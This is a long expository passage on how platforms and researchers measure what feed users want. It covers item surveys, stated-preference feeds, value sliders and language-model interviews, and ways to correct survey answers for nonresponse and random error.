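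Cunningham and colleagues observe that this sensitivity lets a company try out wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies demoting content it already wanted to demote. They cite a claim by former Facebook employees that the company picked "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation. Demoting misinformation may be a good policy, but answers to a question picked for its agreement with existing quality scores will mostly reproduce those scores, so they would be poor evidence of what users want.

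The scale also matters. A yes-or-no question is quick to answer on a phone, but a longer scale should distinguish good items from excellent ones. Workshop participants found it hard to get anything but a 4 or a 5 on five-point scales, partly because "worth your time" is a low bar. To address this, one YouTube survey used the options "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding". Four of the five are favourable, so users who would have chosen 4 or 5 on an ordinary scale can give more varied answers. However, a slightly disappointing video and a dreadful one get the same answer.

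### Asking at once or a day later

The advantage of asking immediately is that the user still remembers the video. This matters in a feed of short clips, because someone who watched ninety of them last night is unlikely to remember the forty-seventh. However, a user who is asked immediately answers in the same state of mind in which she was watching, so if she is watching on impulse, she may answer the survey on impulse too.

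By the next day the impulse has gone, and she knows how tired she is. She may also have found out whether the information was useful, and almost all of the tap video's value depends on that. But the app would have to remind her of the video with a still image or a few seconds of replay, and she might judge the reminder instead of the video. Asking the next day would also miss users who had not come back to the app, some of them because they were fed up with it.

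The next day is not a neutral time to ask either. If guilt about an indulgence fades with time, as Keinan and Kivetz argue, a next-day answer might be harsher than the user's settled view. An immediate question seems better for learning whether a joke was funny, and a delayed one for learning whether the evening was well spent.

A platform could measure the difference by randomly assigning each sampled video to an immediate or a next-day question. It should not ask the same user about the same video twice, because she may try to be consistent. Suppose 70% of users call gossip clips worthwhile immediately and 45% do so the next day, while science videos stay at about 65%. If similar people answered at both times, the drop would suggest that users' first answers about gossip partly reflected the mood of the session. Cunningham and colleagues report that some platforms already ask about the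 last session when the next one begins, though not about single videos.

### How often to interrupt

Frequent questions would let a platform follow each user's tastes, but they would also annoy users and encourage careless answers. Suppose an app has ten million daily users who each watch ninety videos, and it asks about one video in 1,000. Each user then sees a question roughly once every eleven days. If one question in twenty gets an answer, the platform collects 45,000 answers a day, which is plenty for comparing broad kinds of video. But each user gives fewer than two answers a year on average, far too few to learn that person's tastes from answers alone.

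The alternative is to pay a small panel of people to answer many questions. This gives a fuller picture of each person, although people who answer surveys for money may not resemble everyone else.

Questions can also change the behaviour that the platform is measuring. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a suggested break gives System 2 a chance to leave, and a survey card between two clips may do the same. If an A/B test shows cards to only one group, the cards themselves may shorten that group's sessions. Both groups should get the same number of questions, even if the ranking uses only one group's answers.

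### YouTube's satisfaction surveys

YouTube runs the best-known item surveys. *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021) explains how the company came to use them. YouTube first relied on clicks, then added watch time in 2012, after which views immediately fell by 20%. Goodrow, the engineer who wrote the post, conceded that watch time was not enough either, noting that he had sometimes stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language.

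YouTube therefore asks some viewers to rate a video they have watched from one to five stars. It counts only time spent on videos rated four or five stars as "valued watchtime", its own term. It also asks viewers who give a very low or a high rating why they chose it, for example whether the video was inspirational or meaningful. A model then predicts how everyone else would have answered, and YouTube checks the predictions against real answers kept out of the training data.

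Under this definition, a twenty-minute video counts for twenty minutes if the viewer gives it four stars and for nothing if she gives it three. Among well-rated videos, the measure still favours long ones. A forty-second clip that shows her which valve to turn adds forty seconds, even with five stars, while a half-hour of gossip with four stars adds thirty minutes.

YouTube does not treat the answers as final. In its post, the company says that someone may be very satisfied with videos claiming the Earth is flat, but that it still does not want to recommend them.

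YouTube still uses the surveys, and its help pages list them as a way to understand "satisfaction, not just watch time". According to the same pages, recommendations on the home page rely primarily on watch history. In its advice to creators, YouTube names long-term viewer satisfaction as one of the system's two goals and includes survey responses among the signals the system learns from. The 2021 post doesn't state how accurate the predicted answers are or how much weight they have in the ranking, so outsiders cannot judge how much the surveys change what people see.

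### An audit of Twitter's feed

Outside researchers can compare a feed with its users' answers without the platform's help. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, did this for Twitter in February 2023. They recruited American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed.

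Participants then answered questions about all of these tweets in random order, whether or not they would have stopped to read them in the app. The survey took about half an hour and paid $10. People could take part once in each of four periods, and 1,730 responses from 806 people remained after attention checks. For each tweet, the central question was whether participants "want to be shown tweets like" it when they use Twitter, and the possible answers were "No", "Indifferent" and "Yes". Because the question is about future tweets, it measures whether people want to see more like this one, not whether reading it was worth their time.

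Overall, users only slightly preferred the engagement-based tweets. They wanted to see tweets like these in 64.8% of cases, compared with 62.6% for the chronological tweets. Among tweets they considered political, they preferred the chronological ones.

| Political tweets | Chronological | Engagement-based |
|---|---|---|
| User wants to see such tweets | 60% | 56% |
| User does not want to see them | 16% | 22% |
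| Author expresses anger | 52% | 62% |
| Hostile to the other political side | 37% | 44% |

The engagement-based tweets also made users feel 0.17 standard deviations (SD) worse about their political opponents and slightly better about their own side. Users reported more happiness, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety. Milli and colleagues had expected the ranking to make users happier and less angry, because Twitter tests how its rankings affect retention.

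Milli and colleagues then used the answers to build a *stated preference timeline* for each person. They scored each of the roughly twenty tweets the person was asked about as 1 for "Yes", 0 for "Indifferent" or −1 for "No", and kept the ten with the highest scores, breaking ties at random. They had preregistered the main comparison, but not this part of the analysis.

Users' average score rose from 0.51 in the chronological timeline to 0.89 in the stated preference timeline. The score was bound to rise because the same answers were used to select the tweets and to measure the improvement. The effect on hostility is more informative. Relative to the chronological timeline, Twitter's ranking raised hostility to the other side by 0.24 SD, while the stated preference timeline raised it by 0.05 SD.

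However, users' answers account for less than half of this reduction. The rest comes from mixing the two timelines. About half the candidate tweets came from the chronological timeline, so ten tweets picked at random from the pool would have raised hostility by about 0.12 SD.

As a side effect, the stated preference timeline also contained fewer tweets from the user's political opponents than either of the other timelines. It was less hostile mainly because it left out attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side made up 33% of its political tweets, compared with 34% in the engagement-based timeline. Among the political tweets that left-leaning users saw, Twitter's ranking had raised the share from opponents from 8% to 16%, so a feed that followed these users' answers would probably reverse some of that increase.

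This pattern is some evidence that users were not answering only to look good. Someone who wanted to appear fair-minded would presumably have rejected attacks on both sides, unless she thought attacking the other side was admirable. The pattern also suggests that political bias can be part of a person's reflective preferences. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with a study of Facebook by Agan and colleagues, in which ranking by stated preferences reduced people's exposure to their own racial or religious group.

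Milli and colleagues tried a variation that took half a point off any tweet that was hostile to the other side. Scores differ by whole points, so this only reordered tweets to which the user had given the same answer. The change cut attacks on the other side to 17% of political tweets and avoided the loss of opposing views, while satisfying users' stated preferences equally well.

The coarse scale made this possible. The average participant said "Yes" to roughly eleven of her eighteen or so different tweets, but only ten fitted, so the answers often didn't settle which ten to show. A finer scale would have produced fewer ties, and the same reduction in hostility might have required showing people tweets they liked less. A platform can also reduce hostility without asking about each post. Northwestern University (2026) reports that, in an experiment, a feed that gave less prominence to very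 frequent posters and toxic posts cut exposure to toxic content while users still enjoyed the platform.

The audit has several limits. Participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey, and 77% leaned left. They answered for pay, outside the app, and may have grown tired. By the second or third tweet, they knew to expect questions about anger and hostility, which may have made them judge hostile tweets more severely than they would have while scrolling. With about twenty candidate tweets per person, users may have had few civil tweets from opponents to choose from.

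Twitter's feed was also unusual that month. Elon Musk's tweets appeared 1,387 times in the engagement-based timelines, about 8% of the total, and 151 times in the chronological ones. The news site Platformer alleged that Twitter had artificially boosted his tweets, which Musk denied. If the allegation is true, the audit's results reflect that boost as well as the effect of predicting engagement. Later work on X is broadly consistent with the audit. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues studied the feeds of 715 American users in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026). They describe engagement as at best an indirect proxy for the values users say they hold.

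### Whether item surveys improve retention

Milli and colleagues compared timelines at one moment, so they could not tell whether people would return more often to a feed built on their answers. Platforms have the data to measure this. Cunningham and colleagues report on a one-day workshop with 18 participants from seven large platforms, three universities and a research institute. Five of the seven platforms said they already used item surveys, and several platforms had built models to predict the answers. The paper concludes that there is evidence that using such answers in ranking helps retention, and names wider use of item surveys as one of the two most promising strategies for the near future.

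The evidence for this conclusion is thin. Several platforms said that at least one of their models of survey answers correlated with long-term retention, but that other surveys did not. They said the result depended on the survey's wording and on how they defined retention. Cunningham and colleagues say they know of no clear public evidence on this.

Such a correlation could arise even if the ranking had no benefit, because people who already like an app may both rate its videos higher and keep coming back. Choosing the best of several surveys also makes false positives more likely. A company that tested ten useless questions at the usual 5% significance level would have about a 40% chance of finding at least one that seemed related to retention. Many of the workshop participants worked for platforms, so they had seen data that outsiders have not, but readers can't check it.

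There is better public evidence that survey answers change what people see. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political content partly by its predictions of how users would answer a "worth your time" question, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. The test was too short to provide much evidence about retention.

Two experiments with quality scores suggest how long a retention test might need to run. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time was 0.5% lower after three weeks but higher than in the comparison group after three months. Facebook removed many of its quality measures for a random group of users, whose activity was higher after a month but lower after two years. Neither change relied on users' answers about single items, but if the benefits of survey-based ranking take as long to appear, the usual launch test of one or two weeks could reject a change that would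 have increased use later. To find out, a platform would have to use predicted answers in ranking for one random group but not for another, ask both groups the same number of questions, and keep the difference in place for many months.

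## Asking users what kind of feed they want

The woman with the short-video app might honestly say that each of ten gossip clips was worth her time, and still want no more than two in an evening. Questions about single clips can't capture this preference because it concerns the mix. She might also want local news without the crime, or comedy until eleven and nothing afterwards. Researchers have collected such policies for the whole feed by asking people to divide a budget, set sliders or describe a feed in words.

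A user's general statement of what she wants in her feed covers thousands of videos, so a platform can learn something about her without interrupting her after each clip. She also makes the statement before she sees the videos, so it is a kind of advance choice. But a ranking system still has to put particular videos in order, and someone has to work out what her general wish implies for each one.

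### Dividing ten coins

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) studied Americans aged 18 to 24 who got news from social media. Participants first had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. Four posts came from sources the researchers classed as low-quality: an unreliable outlet, a conspiracy site and a highly partisan page from each side. The other four came from a reliable outlet, a fact-checker and two science publications.

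Participants then saw eight new posts of the same kinds and divided ten coins among them, according to how much similar content they wanted in their ideal news feed. They gave significantly more coins to the high-quality sources but had not engaged with them significantly more. This result doesn't show how common such a gap between engagement and stated preference is, because the study kept only people who had engaged with a kind of low-quality news in the mock feed and then given that kind at most one coin. After exclusions and dropouts, 20 people remained.

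Within about a week, these 20 participants took part in an interview. Each chose one of three fictional young people (a liberal activist, an undecided "free thinker" or a conservative) and said what values should guide that person's feed. Participants then arranged 15 posts into an ideal feed, discarding any that did not belong. Finally, the researchers showed them an engagement-maximising feed, which ordered the posts by how much engagement the originals had attracted.

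### Rank-biased overlap

Both feeds drew on the same 15 posts, so counting shared posts would have revealed little. Kim and colleagues instead used *rank-biased overlap* (RBO), which measures the similarity of two ordered lists and gives the most weight to the top. *Assessing top-k preferences* (2020) points out that RBO can also compare lists that differ in length and content.

To calculate it, take the first d items of each list, count how many appear in both, and divide by d. The result is the *agreement* at depth d, or A(d). *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (2024) gives the score as

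RBO = ((1 − p)/p) × Σ A(d) pᵈ

where the sum runs over every depth from 1 down. Lists with nothing in common score 0 and identical lists score 1. The number p, called *persistence*, lies between 0 and 1. *Assessing Efficiency-Effectiveness Tradeoffs in Multi-Stage Retrieval Systems Without Using Relevance Judgments* (2015) explains it through an imagined reader who scans both lists from the top and, after each place, goes on to the next with probability p. The weight on each depth is the probability that the reader stops there.

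Suppose a user would rank four clips in the order repair, science, quarrel, gossip, and an engagement ranking puts them in the opposite order. The two lists are identical from fifth place on.

| Depth | Clips in both lists | Agreement | Weight if p = 0.5 | Weight if p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.090 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.125 | 0.081 |
| 4 and beyond | All | 1 | 0.125 | 0.729 |
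| **RBO** | | | **0.21** | **0.78** |

How similar two lists look depends on how patient the reader is, so a single score means little without something to compare it with. Kim and colleagues compared the scores of participants' feeds with those of random feeds drawn from the same posts. The participants' feeds resembled the engagement feed even less than the random ones did, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. If participants' considered wishes had been unrelated to engagement, their feeds should have scored about the same as the random ones, so participants must have tended to push down or discard what the engagement ranking put first. They favoured trustworthy sources at the top, and their feeds mixed the political sides about as much as the engagement feed did.

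However, the engagement feed reflected the behaviour of everyone who had reacted to the posts on Facebook, not what these participants would have clicked. The comparison therefore combines the difference between wishes and behaviour with the difference between these 20 people and the Facebook users who reacted. Politics probably accounts for some of the difference between the two groups, since the engagement feed leaned right and the participants' feeds leaned left.

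Participants were also choosing for somebody else, an undecided 18-year-old. Kim and colleagues arranged this partly to reduce the pressure to look good, but people readily recommend books they have never finished. The feeds participants designed are therefore better evidence of what they think a feed should be like than of what they want to read themselves.

### Ideal recommendations and lost clicks

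Kim and colleagues' participants never used the feeds they designed. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when people receive what they say they would ideally want, in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*. The researchers asked about single articles, but the word "ideally" prompts people to describe the kind of reader they would like to be, much as a question about the whole feed does.

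The researchers first showed 898 people 52 posts about news articles and asked how much they *actually* wanted to read each article and how much they would *ideally* want to. They then trained models to predict both ratings for ten of the articles from a person's reactions to the other 42. In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants reacted to those 42 posts, and each received a recommendation for one of the other ten articles. They were randomly assigned to get the article the model predicted they would actually want most, the one it predicted they would ideally want most, or a random one.

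Participants could choose to read the recommended article or let the researchers pick one of the ten at random. Whatever they chose, they then read the recommended article and rated it on a seven-point scale. The table covers the 2,504 people for whom the actual and ideal models recommended different articles.

| | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
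| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

The ideal recommendations lowered the click rate by 12 percentage points, or nearly a quarter. The drop across all users would be smaller, because the two models often agreed. If the three groups were of equal size, the models disagreed for about 58% of people, and the average drop was about seven points. Still, 60% of those offered their supposedly ideal article preferred a random one.

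The higher ratings are less independent of the ideal predictions than they seem. In a typical case, the ideal model was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, while the actual model was more likely to recommend an article about a paternity scandal. Someone who believes finance tips are good for her will probably say she would ideally read them, and say afterwards that they left her better off, even if she learnt nothing. Participants also said they would pay about 19% more for the ideal service and were slightly more inclined to use it again, which is more than saying the articles were good for them, but nobody had to pay or come back. A platform that switched to the ideal model would lose clicks immediately, and so far the only evidence that it would gain loyalty is what participants said they intended to do.

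### Turning values into a ranking

In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) started from even more general wishes, using the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 basic human values, which includes caring, achievement, tradition and pleasure. The language model GPT-4o scored every post from 0 to 6 on how strongly it expressed each value. Each user has a weight between −1 and 1 for each value, and the system sorts posts by the weighted sum of their scores, much as an engagement ranking sorts them by a weighted sum of predicted actions.

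Suppose a user gives caring a weight of 1, achievement −0.5 and pleasure 0.25. A post about a neighbour who ran a marathon to raise money for a hospice scores 5 for caring and 4 for achievement, for a total of 5 − 2 = 3. A comedian's clip that scores 6 for pleasure and 0 for the other two gets a total of 1.5, so it ranks lower.

In the first experiment, the weights came from a 57-item questionnaire about participants' personal values. The researchers took up to about 270 posts from each participant's X feed and ranked them by one value the participant held strongly, giving that value a weight of 1 and the rest 0. Participants then saw the top 20 posts beside the top 20 from X's own ranking, without labels, and chose which feed reflected the value more. The 141 participants did this for four values each and were right 76.1% of the time.

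In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders and watched their feed change as they did so. They later had to pick out the feed ranked by their settings, and 63.4% of their answers were correct. People who had moved one slider were right 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who had moved several.

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. If users recognised the right feed in some trials and guessed in the rest, 76.1% accuracy would mean they recognised it in 52% of trials, and 63.4% would mean they recognised it in only 27%. Users therefore often couldn't tell a feed built to their own specification from the one they already had.

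Even perfect recognition would not show that people liked the result. A user who values duty could easily identify a feed of 20 posts about duty and still close the app. The experiments tested whether the system followed the instructions, which a control must do to work, but not whether the instructions were good.

Another problem with the questionnaire is that people's values in life may differ from what they want to see on a screen. A humble person, for example, has no particular reason to want posts about humility. Among the 47 people who could move all 19 sliders, the average correlation between a person's questionnaire scores and slider settings was clearly positive, at 0.39, but the scores accounted for only about 15% of the variation in the settings.

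Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also found almost no correlation between the order of the slider-ranked feeds and X's order, with an average of 0.06 on a scale from −1 to 1. They conclude that current rankings do not reflect the values users want to see. But all the posts came from X's recommended feed, so X had already selected them as likely to interest that user. Two rankings could correlate fairly well across the whole platform and still order the posts in such a selection differently.

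### Interviewing users before building a feed

Users can describe in words a wish that sliders cannot express, such as "caring, but only in political posts", but they often leave out what matters most to them. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) built an automated interviewer to draw out the missing details. It uses the language model GPT-5 to ask what the feed is for, then which topics belong in it, and then what qualities the posts should have. After each answer, the user marks the preference as mildly preferred, preferred or essential. The model then turns the conversation into a written specification. A filter removes irrelevant posts, and a second step scores the rest from 0 to 1 for how well they fit the specification.

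In the main study, 400 American participants first described a feed in their own words. The researchers then randomly assigned them either to do the interview or to write a second description, with instructions to consider the same things the interviewer asks about. For each person, the system built one feed from the first description and another from the interview or second description, using 10,000 to 20,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. Participants rated the top 20 posts in each feed and said which feed they preferred, without being told which was which.

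| Second attempt | Preferred the second feed | No preference | Preferred the first feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| Guided writing | 33% | 37% | 28% |

Participants approved of 56% of the posts in the interview feeds and disliked 22%, compared with 50% and 28% in the feeds from their first descriptions. The interview often helped by clearing up a simple ambiguity. One person had asked for news about "my community", and the interviewer asked where that was. Once the person answered northeast Ohio, local news replaced irrelevant weather alerts in the feed. Another wanted live sports scores but had not named any sports, and the first feed was mostly about soccer, which this person did not want.

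Popowski and colleagues had tested an earlier version on 102 people. Participants approved of 67% of posts in the interview feeds and 60% in both the original and the guided-writing feeds. They also chose one post from each of 20 pairs drawn from their two feeds. The interview feeds matched 61% of these choices, the guided-writing feeds 51% and the original feeds 48%.

A random order would agree with half the choices, so 61% means about 12 pairs in 20 where guessing would get 10. The figure also reflects which posts each feed included, as well as how it ordered them. The researchers treated a post missing from a feed as ranked lower by that feed, so when each post in a pair came from only one feed, the interview feed counted as correct whenever the participant preferred its post.

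Although pilot participants liked more of the posts in the interview version, only 40% preferred that feed overall, while 38% preferred the original. With roughly 50 people interviewed, the pilot was too small to rule out a lead like the one in the main study. Excessive detail in the interview's specifications also contributed to the split. One participant asked for positive posts that would help them enjoy life, but the interview produced a long specification about fashion, and they preferred the original feed because it was more positive. Popowski and colleagues then revised the interviewer's instructions to avoid such detail and added the importance ratings.

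The interview may also change the wishes it is supposed to uncover. Interviewed participants rated even the feeds from their first descriptions lower than participants in the other group did. Popowski and colleagues suggest that the interview had made the interviewed participants think harder about what they wanted. They also saw participants adopt the interviewer's suggestions, sometimes by copying and pasting them. A person may adopt a suggestion because it describes something she already wanted, or because it sounds sensible and saves typing. Interviewing the same people again a week later, with different examples, would help distinguish these cases, because a wish that came from the examples should change with them.

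Some participants may have guessed which feed came from the interview and favoured it because they had put more work into it. Extra effort alone probably does not explain the difference, because the guided-writing group also made a second attempt and showed no clear preference for the result, although that attempt took less time than an interview.

### Letting users write their own feeds

Bluesky already lets people build feeds and share them with others. Tools such as SkyFeed and Graze let a user combine topics, keywords, emotional signals and authors, and some support a language model that judges whether a post fits. According to Popowski and colleagues, tens of thousands of these feeds are available, some with tens of thousands of users. So there is demand for deliberately designed feeds. But when thousands of people subscribe to a feed that one person wrote, most of them have chosen an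 existing policy rather than stated their own. Subscriber numbers also don't show whether people are more satisfied than they would be with an ordinary feed.

Several participants in Kim and colleagues' study asked for more control, including ways to switch between algorithms or sort by reliability. One complained that platforms hide existing controls in their settings, and another expected many people not to care. Earlier research they review found that users often struggle to use such features and have a limited understanding of how their actions shape the feed.

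Results from the guided-writing group in Popowski and colleagues' study suggest that a bigger text box and some advice would not solve this. These participants knew what to consider, but many struggled to think of anything to add, and their two feeds often had many posts in common. The study only compared feeds built from written wishes with each other, so it cannot show whether even the interview feeds were better than an ordinary engagement feed. Users in the Twitter audit wanted to see more tweets like 65% of those the engagement ranking chose. The interview feeds had a lower approval rate, 56%, but the audit asked a different question and Twitter had far more posts to choose from.

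A platform could compare the two by asking users to describe their ideal feed and applying the descriptions for only a random half of them. Everyone should write a description because having a way to control the feed may itself make people happier. Kim and colleagues noticed that the participants most satisfied with their own feeds were those who felt in charge of them. The platform should follow both groups for several weeks and record how many people rewrite or abandon their descriptions. Popowski and colleagues measured satisfaction in a single session, and their system took several minutes to build each feed, which is too slow for live use.

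### Where general wishes fail

Users asked to state a policy for their feed may not know the answer. *Human bias in algorithm design* (2023) warns that people often cannot explain their preferences, because they have access to the result of an intuitive decision but not to the process behind it. A user can tell that one clip was better than another without knowing why, so they may be able to answer a question about a single clip but not state a rule for the whole feed that would produce such judgments.

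A user may also know what kind of feed she wants but not which posts belong in it. Two of Kim and colleagues' participants wanted to build educational and trustworthy feeds but didn't know which news sources were reliable, and they ended up with feeds much like the engagement ranking. A language model or a reliability rating could have applied their criteria better than they did, so in such cases a platform should give more weight to the kind of feed a user says she wants than to the posts she picks.

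A more detailed request helps only if enough posts satisfy it. Suppose a pool of 20,000 posts contains 200 about *Star Wars*, and a fan adds four further conditions about tone, length, sourcing and novelty. If half the posts meet each condition, independently of the others, only 12 or 13 meet all four. A feed of 20 must then include posts that don't meet every condition. If the ranking gives tone as much weight as topic, some of those posts won't be about *Star Wars*. One participant in the main study made this complaint about an interview feed. Popowski and colleagues suggest searching a larger pool or warning the user when it contains too few matching posts.

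Scoring each post separately is another difficulty, because a preference about the mix doesn't determine how any one post should score. If a user gives gossip two coins out of ten, a system will fill all 20 places with gossip clips if it scores them slightly above everything else, and show none if it scores them slightly below. To follow her allocation, it would have to reserve four places for gossip and rank clips only within each category. Popowski and colleagues' system could not do this, even for participants who had a particular balance in mind.

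Users also have to predict what a setting will do. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues consider this a general challenge for such controls, and a harder one when several values conflict. Updating the feed as users move the sliders helps them judge the first screen of posts, but not how they will feel about the feed after a week, or on an evening when they are too tired for the posts they asked for.

When the mix a user asks for conflicts with her ratings of single items, either could be the better guide. Suppose she gives gossip two of the ten coins she divides among topics but, when the app asks about single clips, says 90% of the gossip and only 60% of the science was worth her time. Both answers may be accurate, if she enjoys a little gossip but not a whole evening of it. Or the coins may reflect the person she would like to be. A platform could find out by randomly giving similar users feeds with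 20%, 40% or 60% gossip for a few weeks and asking them the next day about the whole evening. If satisfaction were highest at 20%, the coins would be the better guide to the mix. If it were highest at 60%, the single-clip answers would be. The second result would be more convincing, because any guilt about gossip would have lowered the ratings of the 60% feed.

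## Errors in the answers and how to correct for them

An experiment that gives users feeds with 20%, 40% or 60% gossip is only as reliable as the answers they give the next day. Dissatisfied users may not answer at all. Others tap the wrong button or give the answer they think they should. A user may also answer differently in March than in January because the feed has changed her taste. Collecting more answers averages out accidental taps but does not reduce the other errors.

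### People who don't answer

*Nonresponse bias* is the error that arises when people who answer a survey differ from people who don't. Suppose an app asks 1,000 people whether they are satisfied, and half of them are. If 4% of the satisfied people and 1% of the others answer, the app receives 20 favourable answers and 5 unfavourable ones, so 80% of its answers are favourable. Asking a million people would produce the same 80% with a misleadingly small margin of error.

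The usual remedy is *propensity weighting*, which divides each answer by the probability that the person would respond. An answer from someone with a 4% chance of responding counts as 25 answers, and one from someone with a 1% chance counts as 100. In the example, the group of 20 answers and the group of 5 each come to 500 (20 × 25 and 5 × 100), which gives the correct share of one half. But the app can't calculate these weights, because the chance of responding depends on the opinion the question is meant to measure. The only rate available is the overall one, 25 responses per 1,000 people, and giving every answer the corresponding weight of 40 leaves the estimate at 80%.

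Weighting works when something the app has recorded explains who answers. Suppose 500 frequent visitors answer 4% of the time and 500 occasional visitors answer 1% of the time, whatever they think of the app. If 80% of frequent visitors and 20% of occasional visitors are satisfied, the app receives 17 favourable answers out of 25, or 68%. Weighting counts each frequent visitor's answer as 25 people, because 1 in 25 of them answers, and each occasional visitor's answer as 100. The 16 favourable answers from frequent visitors and the one from an occasional visitor then represent 500 people out of 1,000, or 50%, which is the true share. This correction works only if people with the same recorded characteristics are equally likely to answer whatever their opinion, and the answers alone can't show whether they are.

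A platform can come closer to meeting this condition by recording something similar to the user's opinion beforehand. *You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) used data from the film site MovieLens, which asked members how they expected to rate films they had not seen. Members ignored 98.8% of about three million such prompts. When they answered, they later rated 10.2% of the films they had expected to give five stars, but only 0.6% of those they had expected to give one. Chen and colleagues included these expectations in the weights they used to make the later ratings represent all guesses about reasonably popular films. Weighting raised the correlation between expected and later ratings from 0.69 to 0.75, but made the estimate less precise, because the 496 ratings now carried about as much information as 170 equally weighted ones. The method also still relies on the assumption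 that nothing unrecorded links a member's opinion of a film to her decision to rate it.

The most direct way to learn about silent users is to follow up with a small sample of them. In the first example, the app could pay 100 of the 975 people who didn't answer to reply. About 49 would turn out to be satisfied, which would bring the overall estimate back to 50%. Before the follow-up, the true share could have been anything from 2% to 99.5%. Even if 20 of the 100 still refused, the range would shrink to about 20 percentage points, apart from sampling error. But payment might make people more polite about the app, so the platform should vary the amount and check whether the answers change.

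Random assignment doesn't remove the problem either. *User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (2019) considers A/B tests with optional surveys, where the two versions may attract different respondents. Suppose half the users of each version are satisfied, and 4% of those satisfied users answer the survey. Dissatisfied users answer 1% of the time with the old version but 2% with the new one, because it irritates them more. For every 1,000 people asked, favourable answers stay at 20 while unfavourable ones rise from 5 to 10, so satisfaction seems to drop from 80% to 67% although nobody's opinion has changed. A difference in response rates, here 2.5% against 3%, is a warning sign, but equal rates are only mildly reassuring because different people may have answered.

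### Weighting at Google and TikTok

Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues (2020), in *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias*, applied weighting to a large recommender system at Google where users answered roughly 2% of surveys. They found that response rates rose with satisfaction scores. People who don't answer give no score, so this finding must be based on comparing groups of surveys or on estimated scores. It is still good evidence that a model trained on the raw answers learns mostly from satisfied people.

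They trained one neural network to predict, for each user and video, whether the user would answer a survey and what score she would give. The network can use every survey shown, including the unanswered ones, to learn the first prediction. It weights each error in predicting a score by the inverse of the predicted probability that the user would answer.

Very large weights make the results unstable. In the example with frequent and occasional visitors, each occasional visitor's answer counts for 100 people, so if one of them changed her answer, the estimate would move by ten percentage points. Christakopoulou and colleagues therefore limited the weights to a range set by the middle half of the predicted response rates, and they acknowledge that this leaves some bias. If the weights in the example were limited to 40 and 80 when the correct weights are 25 and 100, the estimate would be 60%,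 which is better than the unweighted 68% but still well above the true 50%.

The weighted model predicted scores more accurately for users who were unlikely to answer, and no less accurately for the rest. In a live test, unsatisfying engagement fell overall and fell most in the groups with low response rates, but it rose slightly in the group that answered most. The researchers had assigned users to these groups at random, so some of the differences in response rate between them were probably due to chance. The accuracy figures can also cover only answered surveys, and reluctant users who eventually reply may not represent those who never do.

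*USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) takes a similar approach to surveys in TikTok's feed, which ask whether users liked a video or found it inappropriate. The number of answers a user had already submitted was one of the most useful predictors of whether she would submit another. Among answers from the quarter of cases where a reply was predicted to be least likely, the original model predicted a rate of complaints about sexual content that was only 26% of the actual rate. Weighting raised this to 54%.

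Weighting also increased the new model's apparent benefit. The share of complaints about sexual content fell by 1.44% in the raw answers, but by 3.9% when Yu and colleagues weighted the test results as well. They take the larger figure as support for the method. It could equally reflect errors in the weights, because the same model of who answers was used both to produce the new ranking and to evaluate it. Paying users in both groups who hadn't answered to take part in a follow-up would be a more independent test.

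### Answers that are wrong at random

People also mis-tap, misread the question or answer just to make the card go away. Suppose 20% of users want more videos like the one they have just seen, and 10% of all answers are wrong. Of every 100 users, 18 want more and say yes, while 8 don't want more but say yes by mistake. Only about 69% of the 26 yeses are therefore correct. Yeses are less reliable than noes in this example because far more users don't want similar videos than do, so more of them can say yes by mistake.

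If the platform knows the error rate, it can correct the overall share of users who want more videos: (0.26 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.20) = 0.20. This doesn't show which yeses are mistaken, which the platform needs to know to rank videos for each user. Asking twice helps with this. If the errors are independent, about 95% of users who say yes both times mean it, although some who want more videos won't say yes both times. The platform can also estimate the error rate from how often the two answers disagree. If one answer in ten is wrong, a user's two answers will disagree 18% of the time, provided that she hasn't changed her mind and isn't repeating her first answer from memory.

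Studies of ratings have found plenty of such disagreement. Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver (2009) showed in *I Like It... I Like It Not* that the same user rates the same item differently on different occasions. In a follow-up, listed in ACM RecSys' *Session: Trust & Evaluation*, the three researchers and Nava Tintarev proposed asking users to rate items again and using the second ratings to reduce noise before training a recommender.

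More recent figures come from MovieLens, where 615 members rated 1,444 films a second time, typically three years after the first. According to Chen and colleagues, the two ratings correlated at 0.86 and were identical in 49% of cases. The 49% figure understates how consistent members were, since the scale has ten steps and many of the changes were presumably small. A member's earlier and later ratings put pairs of films in the same order 86% of the time. Film lovers who keep records of what they watch are probably more consistent than people rating clips they will soon forget.

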